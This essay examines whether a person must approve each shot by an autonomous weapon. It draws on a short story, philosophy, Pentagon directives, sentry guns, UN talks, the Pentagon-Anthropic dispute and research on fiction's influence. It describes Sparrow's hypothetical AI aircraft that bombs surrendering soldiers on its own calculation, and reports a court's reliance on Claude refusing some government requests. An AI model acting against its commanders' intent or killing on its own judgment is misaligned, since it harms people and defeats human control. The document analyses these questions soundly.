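An invented example shows how much her numbers matter. Suppose 1,000 children run towards American soldiers, and five are carrying bombs that would each kill four Americans as well as the child. If the drone never shoots children, 20 Americans die. Under the weaker rule, it shoots four of the five bombers, and the fifth kills four Americans. The drone also mistakes 2 per cent of the other children, about 20, for bombers and kills them.

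| Value of an American life | Value of a local child's life | Loss if the drone never shoots children | Loss under the weaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 | 28 |

Kyra should leave the rule alone if all lives count equally, but weaken it if an American life counts double. The drone's sensors are equally accurate in both rows, and improving them would not help her decide which row to use.

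Schotland concludes that the fault lies in a system that leaves the final choice to a formula, and that a human operator should stay in the loop to make finer judgements and answer for them. An operator could have helped, for example by noticing that the boy was smiling or by asking the American on the ground whether he could see a bomb. If she had judged wrongly, the other drones would not all have shared her error.

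But the operator would have had the same pictures, the same warning about child soldiers and a few seconds to decide. Having more time does not guarantee that people will judge correctly either. In August 2021, American drone crews followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that the driver was loading explosives and fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver was an aid worker who had been loading water containers.

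The story also already contains a good deal of human judgement. Kyra knows what the rule about children is for, doubts the numbers, and changes the code anyway. Working in an office, she decides about the boy some time before he runs across the market, without knowing that he exists. Her eagerness to spare people pain doesn't help him. Publishers Weekly's review of *Deserts of Fire*, an anthology that reprinted the story, remarks that her conscientiousness makes the drones more effective killers.

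Schotland reads the trauma of drone operators as a sign that they take responsibility for killing, and thinks Kyra was wrong to try to eliminate it through engineering. The argument has some merit, because someone who expects to feel terrible may check more carefully before firing. But the guilt Kyra's father felt came too late to help any of the 3,251, and it did great harm to his family.

### Nobody to blame

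Kyra, who changed the rule, her boss, who told her to, and the army that bought the result could all be blamed for the boy's death. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers a different sort of machine, one whose choices its makers couldn't have predicted. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

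Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. Besides, a machine that learns from experience will make choices they neither intended nor foresaw. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer took a risk in sending the aircraft, as a gunner does when a shell may land off target. But the more freely the machine chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls what it does, and the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.
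- The machine itself can't be a proper object of blame, because blame implies that punishment would make sense. An army could dock its wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that people could feel sorry for.

This is the responsibility gap, and Sparrow thinks it makes the weapon unethical. He argues that someone must be answerable for each death in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. An army could declare the officer responsible, but that would be unjust to the officer. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to deserve punishment.

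The comparison with children also suggests a reply. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese warlord Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. The court didn't need to show that he controlled every shot they fired. Similarly, an officer might be guilty of releasing a machine that nobody can predict. Schieman likewise holds in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully. The reply works best when the officer had reason to expect trouble. If the machine had behaved perfectly for ten years, it would be harder to say what the officer did wrong.

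Michael Robillard rejects the middle category. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that Sparrow's objection and the one from Purves and his co-authors are both flawed, and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2017), he concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us". If he is right, the machine's apparent decision is the delayed effect of decisions by people like Kyra. This fits "In the Loop" well, but it is less convincing for Sparrow's aircraft, because none of the people involved decided to bomb prisoners.

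Another proposal is for a general to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would be useful because a general who might go to prison would insist on more testing. But volunteering for punishment doesn't make anyone guilty, and relatives who want to know why their son died would learn only who had accepted responsibility.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, proposes that engineers build machines that can interpret human blame and respond to it. A robot that corrected itself after a reprimand would be worth having, but it wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who requires real suffering. He points out that if machines could suffer as people do, we would have to mourn them when they were destroyed, and sending them to war would no longer spare anyone.

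Sparrow accepts that an authorisation lock would avoid his problem for a while, but he expects the need for speed and the threat of jamming to lead to the lock's removal eventually. He also notes that a version of the problem remains even with a person in charge. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame. The sergeant would be in a similar position if the robot had labelled the pipe "rifle" on her screen.

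People can also leave a gap in responsibility when no machine makes the decision. After the Kabul attack, an Air Force investigation found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon announced in December 2021 that it would punish nobody. Sparrow could answer that everybody at least knew whom to investigate, and that accidents with no culprit are inevitable in war, but that he objects to a weapon that routinely produces them. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, treats the gap as a real problem that armies can address, which seems fair if they decide who will answer for a machine before they switch it on.

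### What an army owes the man it kills

Many people would find it degrading for a machine to choose who dies, even if somebody were answerable for every death and every victim were a lawful target. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* explains this with the example of an artificial judge. The machine might consider more evidence than a human judge could, but it can't put itself in the defendant's place. The article argues that deciding whether people live or die without relating to them in this way puts them through an impersonal process that disrespects them as human beings.

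One difficulty is that much of the killing in war is impersonal. An artillery crew may never see the people it hits, and a cruise missile has no empathy. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that the objection to autonomous weapons still differs from objections to long-range weapons that people guide, because soldiers on both sides enter a kind of bargain. Each gives up the right not to be a target, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. On their account, a commander who lets a machine decide whom to kill breaks that bargain.

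This explains why a missile might be acceptable when a robot is not, but it depends on an agreement that few soldiers have heard of. Conscripts, who have no choice about fighting, can hardly have negotiated its terms. The agreement also covers only combatants, so it does not apply to the boy in the market.

Under the dignity argument, the operator must also do more than release a lock. If killing a man without considering him as a person is disrespectful, it remains so when an analyst has checked only that he is male. A sergeant who says yes while reading her messages has released the lock, but she hasn't given the man on the fence the consideration that, on this argument, he is owed.

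### If the machines improve

People who want a human to decide may be concerned about accuracy, responsibility or dignity, and better machines would affect these reasons differently.

Accuracy is the most vulnerable. Let *e* be the share of the robot's proposed shots that are wrongful, *c* the share of those that the sergeant catches, and *b* the share of justified shots that she blocks by mistake. If *W* is the harm of a wrongful shot and *M* the harm of failing to stop a real attacker, her approval does more good than harm when

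*ecW* > (1 − *e*)*bM*.

Suppose the human supervisor blocks half of the robot's wrongful shots and 1 per cent of its justified ones. If 5 per cent of 1,000 proposed shots are wrongful, she prevents 25 wrongful shots and blocks about 10 justified ones. If engineers cut the robot's error rate to half a per cent, she prevents only two or three wrongful shots and still blocks about 10 justified ones. She is just as careful as before, but she now does more harm than good unless a wrongful death is at least four times as bad as a missed attacker.

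Responsibility would still matter after this improvement, because someone must answer for even a rare wrongful death. But that doesn't clearly require a person to approve each shot. An officer who tested the robot properly, decided where to use it and agreed to answer for the results might be enough, particularly if the robot had become more predictable as well as more accurate.

The argument from dignity holds up best as robots make fewer mistakes, because it never depended on those mistakes. It would lose its force only if machines came to understand what a death means, and a lower error rate is no evidence of that. But because the argument doesn't depend on results, anyone who relies on it alone must be willing to keep the sergeant at her screen even after her decisions have begun to cause more deaths than they prevent.

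## What governments and companies actually require

Some soldiers already do the sergeant's job of giving a machine permission to fire. Two South Korean companies have built sentry guns that find a target by themselves and then wait for a person's permission to shoot. These are probably the closest real machines to the robot at the depot. Most official rules require less human control than these guns have.

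### Two sentry guns that wait

Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1 in 2006 for use on South Korea's border with the North. It has day and night cameras and a machine gun, and it can demand a password from someone who comes close. Accounts differ on whether it can fire without permission. In 2007 a Samsung engineer told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a person should make the final decision to shoot, but the magazine added that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a person's approval. If that was right, the soldier's permission was a setting that somebody could change. A company spokesman said in 2010 that the gun could not automatically fire at what it detected.

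The history of the Super aEgis II, a heavier gun made by DoDAAM, is clearer. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC in 2015 that the original version fired by itself. Customers wanted safeguards because they were afraid the gun would make a mistake, and DoDAAM added them without technical difficulty. The operator now types a password to unlock the gun, then manually gives it permission to shoot.

The Super aEgis II has a complete authorisation lock, because the password checks who the operator is and the manual step requires a decision about the target. The lock was added because buyers asked for it. An army more worried about speed than mistakes could presumably ask for the original version, and there would be no technical obstacle to supplying it.

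### What the Pentagon means by judgement

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that somebody must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon can then operate by itself, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot.

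An officer at the depot could think about who is likely to climb the fence, then switch the robot on at dusk and go to bed. If it shot the plumber at two in the morning, she would still have exercised human judgement. It is harder to say whether she had exercised an appropriate level of it, because the directive doesn't define the term. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

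Nor does the directive ban any type of autonomous weapon, as an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks points out. What it mainly requires is approval of the weapon itself. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the armed forces put the weapon into use. Whether the depot sentry would need their approval depends on how the army meant to use it:

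- A sentry that always waits for the sergeant is semi-autonomous and doesn't need it.
- A sentry with a second mode, in which it fires without asking, does need it, even if the army plans to leave the lock on.
- A sentry that only shoots down incoming rockets, while a person supervises, doesn't need it, because the targets are objects and there is little time.
- A sentry that shoots people without asking needs it, and once it has it, may shoot them.

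Even if the sergeant gave the fourth sentry permission in advance to shoot anyone with a long object, it would not be equivalent to the first. The directive lets one approval cover a "specific target group", but not a general class of targets.

These approvals could stop a badly designed robot long before it reached the yard, which no sergeant could do. It is hard to tell how often they have stopped one. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch, and in 2023 an official declined to say whether any had gone through it since. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for "urgent military need". The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notifying Congress of these waivers. The directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to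 police robots.

### If the telephone line goes dead

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications, such as a jammed drone, could not choose a new target.

The 2023 version no longer contains that sentence. The result should be much the same for a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition still limits it to targets an operator has selected. But the definition describes what the weapon is "intended" to do, while the old sentence required engineers to prepare for a particular failure.

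A more general clause still requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other factors that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Human Rights Watch considered the mention of area, added in 2023, an improvement.

Suppose the Pentagon has approved a sentry robot that fires without asking, and an officer sets it to guard a yard until six in the morning. If its communications line fails at midnight, the robot can keep shooting intruders until six because it is still within its limits, but then it has to stop or ask. The directive therefore makes the robot ask when its instructions run out, while a permission lock would make it ask before every shot.

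### Pressure to move faster

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

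A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rushed update. One of his concerns was that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. A lock would help against this only if the operator could detect the trick.

The US military's doctrine allows for a smaller role for such an operator in future. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, people currently initiate actions, but in future there may be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The sergeant would then move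 from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. But the directive would allow the department to change that practice.

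Even the existing guidelines need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons, so the survey can't show how many armed machines lack proper checks.

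Congress might still write firmer rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate draft of the next defence act would regulate autonomous weapons, while the shorter House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its directive. Neither set of provisions was certain to pass.

### Judgement or control

Campaigners for a treaty prefer the word "control" to "judgement". The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, which became the usual name for what the campaigners want. The United States has repeatedly objected to "control" in the UN talks, and the Pentagon deleted several uses of the word from the directive in 2023. An official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that "control" had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from "judgement".

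Human Rights Watch replies that control covers both the judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An officer who switches on the sentry at dusk has used her judgement, but she does not have control if she can no longer affect what the robot does to the plumber when he climbs the fence.

The War on the Rocks article objects that talk of a "loop" wrongly suggests constant human oversight, which even ordinary weapons don't have. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, for example. But the gunner has already chosen where it will land, so nothing has to distinguish the plumber from a saboteur after firing. The comparison works better for a robot with a very limited choice of targets than for one that guards a fence all night.

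Just Security observes that "meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate". In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, tried to be more concrete. It proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on their use near civilians. It also proposed that a person be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

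Under these proposals, a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles without a human's permission. The depot sentry could not shoot a man unless a person had selected him, so for human targets the proposals come close to requiring an authorisation lock, though an army could also comply by using a remote-controlled gun. A ban on autonomous weapons alone might be satisfied by a sergeant who approves every picture without looking at it, which is one reason campaigners insist that the control be meaningful.

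### Two more years of talks

Diplomats have discussed these ideas since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

In September 2026 the convention's group of government experts reached consensus on a text setting out the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the text didn't determine the instrument's legal nature, so countries could accept it whether or not they wanted a treaty. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the Americans' term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control".

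The experts' working description of an autonomous weapon would also matter to makers of sentry guns. The group's chair said in September that the description depends on what a system can do. On that reading, the Super aEgis II might count as an autonomous weapon if its software still contains the old automatic firing mode.

Before the convention's Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use the experts' text as the basis for a treaty and to finish negotiating it within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

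LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on one in The Guardian, says that Russia obstructed tighter limits on autonomous weapons by dragging out UN talks. Russia has long maintained that the existing laws of war are enough. The United States has also opposed new binding law, preferring voluntary commitments such as a code of conduct it proposed in 2021. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, even though its forces use drones that can finish an attack after losing the signal.

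The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, after all-night talks. The countries agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

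Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The convention's members have agreed for the first time to draw up an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028. Until then, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to these weapons but don't require a person to approve each shot.

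Supporters of a treaty could take it to the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on an instrument. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines was also negotiated outside the convention, after talks inside it produced only partial limits. It led most of the world to give up the weapon, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably be stricter than anything the convention's members can agree on, but the countries most able to build such weapons probably wouldn't join.

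### A supplier that set its own limits

Customers asked DoDAAM to restrict its gun, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to remove restrictions on its model Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted its contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic set its limit on weapons because it considered the most advanced current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. This reason depends on accuracy, so the case for the limit would weaken as models improved. The limit keeps Claude out of weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but it doesn't require a lock, and it doesn't cover a weapon that waits for a person's approval,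 however hurried that approval is.

The Pentagon's objection was partly about who gets to decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". If the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, as its official said, the limit on weapons would have restricted it little at the time. But it would have given a company a say in what the military could do later.

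On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

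In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, which she read as covering only those who act with hostile intent. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the appeals court didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The court held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive, and that the Pentagon only needed to be reasonable in seeing a risk.

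The appeals court relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from government users and on Anthropic's suggestion that its terms might rule out a planned operation overseas. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

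A missile defence that stops working because of a contract dispute would be a serious danger, and a commander can't plan around a refusal he doesn't expect. But by this reasoning almost any restriction a supplier builds into a military system can look like a security risk, even one it has announced. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

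On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have decided by early December, and in the meantime the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems.

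Neither court had to decide whether a person should approve an attack. The June memorandum from the White House bears more directly on who may require that approval, because it tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. An army could still order a sentry gun with a lock that stops it from firing without a person's permission, and decide when to remove the lock. A manufacturer that made the lock permanent would have trouble selling the gun to the Pentagon.

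### Compared with a lock on every shot

| Rule or machine | Must a person approve each shot? | What happens if nobody answers? | Who can change this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The depot sentry | Yes | It holds its fire | Whoever controls the lock |
| Super aEgis II, as of 2015 | Yes | It holds its fire | The maker, at a customer's request |
| SGR-A1 | Yes, according to Samsung; a 2007 report described an automatic mode | It holds its fire, unless it has that mode and somebody has turned it on | Unclear |
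| Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons | No, but a person must select the target or a specific group of targets | The weapon may finish attacking those targets but not choose others | The Pentagon |
| Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons | No; officials approve the weapon, and a commander decides to use it | The weapon may continue within its set limits | The Pentagon, whose deputy secretary can waive the review |
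| Existing laws of war | No | They have no specific rule | States, by treaty |
| Red Cross proposals | In effect yes for human targets, though one approval might cover several shots; no for many objects | The weapon may not choose a person to attack | States, if they adopt them |
| Anthropic's terms for Claude | No, but they rule out fully autonomous weapons | They leave this to the weapon's designers | Anthropic, though the Pentagon can refuse to buy |

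## Whether the fiction has influenced the debate

People on both sides of the argument over these rules believe that films have affected it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, wonders in his book whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018).

Whether fiction has influenced the debate could matter legally. Where no treaty rule applies, a passage in the laws of war called the Martens Clause protects people under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have used opinion polls to argue that autonomous weapons offend that conscience. If respondents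 were mostly reacting to films such as *The Terminator*, governments would have a reason to discount the polls.

Films could influence the debate in three ways. They may make people afraid of autonomous weapons. They may give campaigners and journalists a shared language, even if they change nobody's opinion. They may also mislead people, including supporters of the weapons, about what the weapons are like.

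### Whether films make people afraid

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the claim about fear in an experiment, which they summarised in Good Authority, a political science site for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of various hit films and television shows they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half were asked this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had just been thinking about films, and half were asked afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

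Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. Only the keenest viewers of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but their summary gives no figure for it.

A sample of 1,000 could easily miss a small effect. Suppose the question was a simple yes or no, and about half of each group of 500 opposed the weapons. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about

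1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.06,

or six percentage points either way. If the reminder moved opinion by three points, the experiment would usually fail to detect it. The result for the keenest viewers is less precise still. If they made up a tenth of the sample, with 50 in each group, the margin would be about 20 points.

Young and Carpenter could randomize who saw the film questions first, but not how much science fiction people had already watched. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines turn on their owners. This could explain why fans oppose the weapons more, but not why a reminder increased their opposition. However, reading a list of titles is much less exposure to fiction than watching a two-hour film.

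When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. That is some evidence against the claim about fear, though people don't always know where their opinions come from.

Carpenter found much the same in an earlier survey. Support for a campaign to ban the weapons didn't change when she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of describing it neutrally. She concluded that campaigners "are channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

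Arguments about military need appear to have more effect than the label "killer robots". Michael Horowitz, whose research built on Carpenter's, reported in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. An official who says the enemy already has such weapons may therefore change more minds than a campaigner who uses the label.

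People's views of ordinary AI may matter too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support across the six was a belief that AI in general is beneficial. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for one use, lethal force with no human control, which was the least popular in every country. The analysis didn't include people's taste in films, so fiction may still have influenced some of these beliefs.

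### A shared language

Carpenter also studied the campaigners themselves. She observed that scholars often asserted that popular culture affected international policy but seldom checked by watching people make that policy. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners in depth and took part in key campaign events as an observer. She used this evidence to examine and extend "constitutive" theories of fiction, which hold that stories help to define what an issue is, whether or not they push people towards one side.

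The phrase "killer robot" shows how fiction could influence the debate. It groups very different machines, such as a sentry gun, a swarm of drones and a missile that picks its own target, into one subject that a journalist can explain in a sentence. When diplomats first met at the UN to discuss the weapons in May 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the second *Terminator* film. That month Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign against them, published an article called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaign had published an approving review of *RoboCop* a few months earlier.

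The name seems to affect press coverage, as Carpenter acknowledges, so it may have helped the campaign even if it did not frighten people. Interviews and observation can show how campaigners use films, but not whether they would have achieved less without them. The landmine campaign won its treaty without the help of a famous film.

Officials use fiction as well. In their edited collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue that people fill the large gaps in definitions of these weapons with imagined machines. They point out that armed forces sometimes do this deliberately, by using fictional accounts of the future to inform real decisions. The French defence ministry, for example, recruited science fiction writers to a group called the Red Team to imagine future threats.

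A film can also reach a policymaker directly. Reynolds (2023) mentions research showing that fiction shaped how officials thought about security problems in the Cold War. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames* and soon afterwards asked his senior military adviser whether somebody could really break into the military's computers. The adviser reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. His question was about the teenage hacker in the film, not the code that keeps the computer from launching the missiles, so a film can influence policy without changing what anyone thinks about the safeguard it depicts.

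### What people say has influenced them

Bächle and Bareis's collection includes a survey by Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan, who asked people in India about stories of weaponised AI. The polling company YouGov put ten questions to 510 adults online in January 2023. Some of the questions concerned four types of story:

- "Dominance", in which AI produces better weapons, which can attack or protect the people who made them.
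- "Uprising", in which a malevolent AI overthrows its creators.
- "Alienation", in which AI raises doubts about what it means to be human.
- "Gratification", in which AI provides friendship, service or guardianship.

When asked which type had influenced them most, 35 per cent chose dominance, 25 per cent uprising, 19 per cent alienation and 16 per cent gratification. Fifty-seven per cent said that popular culture had influenced their view on whether governments should regulate such technology. But when Bode and Mohan asked how, half said they didn't know. Another 15 per cent gave unusable answers, including text copied from websites or apparently written by AI.

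Bode and Mohan accept that they can't judge how much popular culture affects Indian views on regulation. Their questions were in English, which most Indians don't speak. People spent only three or four minutes on the ten questions, five of which asked for an answer in their own words.

The most interesting answers concerned stories the survey hadn't listed. Many people named the Tamil film *Robot* (2010), in which a scientist called Vaseegaran builds an android, Chitti, for the Indian army. An official committee rejects Chitti because it might kill people. Vaseegaran gives it emotions, and the army gets approval to use it. Then a rival scientist installs a red chip that makes Chitti malicious, and it builds an army of copies of itself. Much like the Pentagon's senior reviewers, the officials in *Robot* approve the machine rather than each shot, and their approval gives little protection once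 somebody has changed the chip.

A few survey respondents mentioned the *Mahabharata*, an ancient Indian epic. Bode and Mohan presume they were thinking of weapons such as the god Krishna's discus, which finds its own target and returns to him. The discus acts only at Krishna's command, so it resembles an armed robot with an authorisation lock more closely than most of the other examples in the survey.

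Bode and colleagues compared the Indian answers with those of about 500 people each in France, Japan and the United States.

| Country | Had popular culture influenced their view on regulation? | "I don't know" when asked to explain |
|---|---|---|
| India | 57% said yes | 50% |
| United States | 51% said yes | 42% |
| France | 39% said yes | 58% |
| Japan | 51% were unsure | 76% |

People who say a film influenced them are guessing about their own minds, and the second column suggests that many could not support the guess. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that some questions required a lot of introspection, and they didn't set out to prove that stories cause opinions.

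Polls by the research company Ipsos for the campaign give another reason for doubt. In 2020, 56 per cent of people in India supported autonomous weapons, while about 59 per cent in Japan opposed them. Yet most of the Indians in Bode and Mohan's survey knew the uprising story, while Astro Boy, a robot who helps people, is one of Japan's best-loved fictional characters. If frightening stories produced opposition and friendly ones produced support, one might expect the opposite result. India's border disputes and Japan's pacifist constitution could easily outweigh any effect of films, so comparing the two countries isn't conclusive, but it makes it harder to treat a nation's robot stories as a guide to its views on weapons.

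### How often fictional drones act alone

Jill Walker Rettberg and her colleagues studied the fiction another way, by counting what its machines do. They built a database of 500 artworks, games and stories that feature "machine vision", technology that records or interprets images. Drones appear in 72 of them, of which 48 are films, series or novels and 18 are video games. For the important scenes, the researchers chose verbs to describe what each person or machine was doing.

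Rettberg (2022), in *Controlling Drones in Contemporary Science Fiction*, analysed 259 actions by drones. The most common verb was "recording", with about 16 instances. "Killing" had about 11 (4.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for all the technologies in the database), and "controlled" had about 7 (2.7 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent).

The same drone can be both "killing" and "controlled", and a drone that kills may have a pilot who is not in the scene, so it doesn't follow that 11 drones acted alone and 7 had a human in charge. In an episode of the Norwegian series *Beforeigners*, a drone hunts down a man called Navn in a forest and shoots him. The picture switches to the drone's view, with a green tint and a target over Navn, but the scene doesn't show whether anybody is controlling the drone.

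The published figures therefore don't show how often fictional drones need a person's permission. Somebody could find out by recording, for each killing, who chose the target, who released the weapon and whether anyone could have stopped it. This wouldn't take long, but with only about 11 killings, the answer would be a rough guide at best. Rettberg and her colleagues also chose works that feature machine vision, so an armed robot whose eyesight plays no part in the story might not appear in the database.

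Rettberg finds that the verbs commonly used with drones make them look like tools under human control, but that individual scenes are more complicated. In one novel, protesters bring down police drones. In another, a spaceship's AI has drones so prone to false alarms that it attacks the shadows of two trees. In both, the person or AI in charge can't rely on the drones, and requiring permission to fire wouldn't solve that problem.

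### Whether *The Terminator* is a distraction

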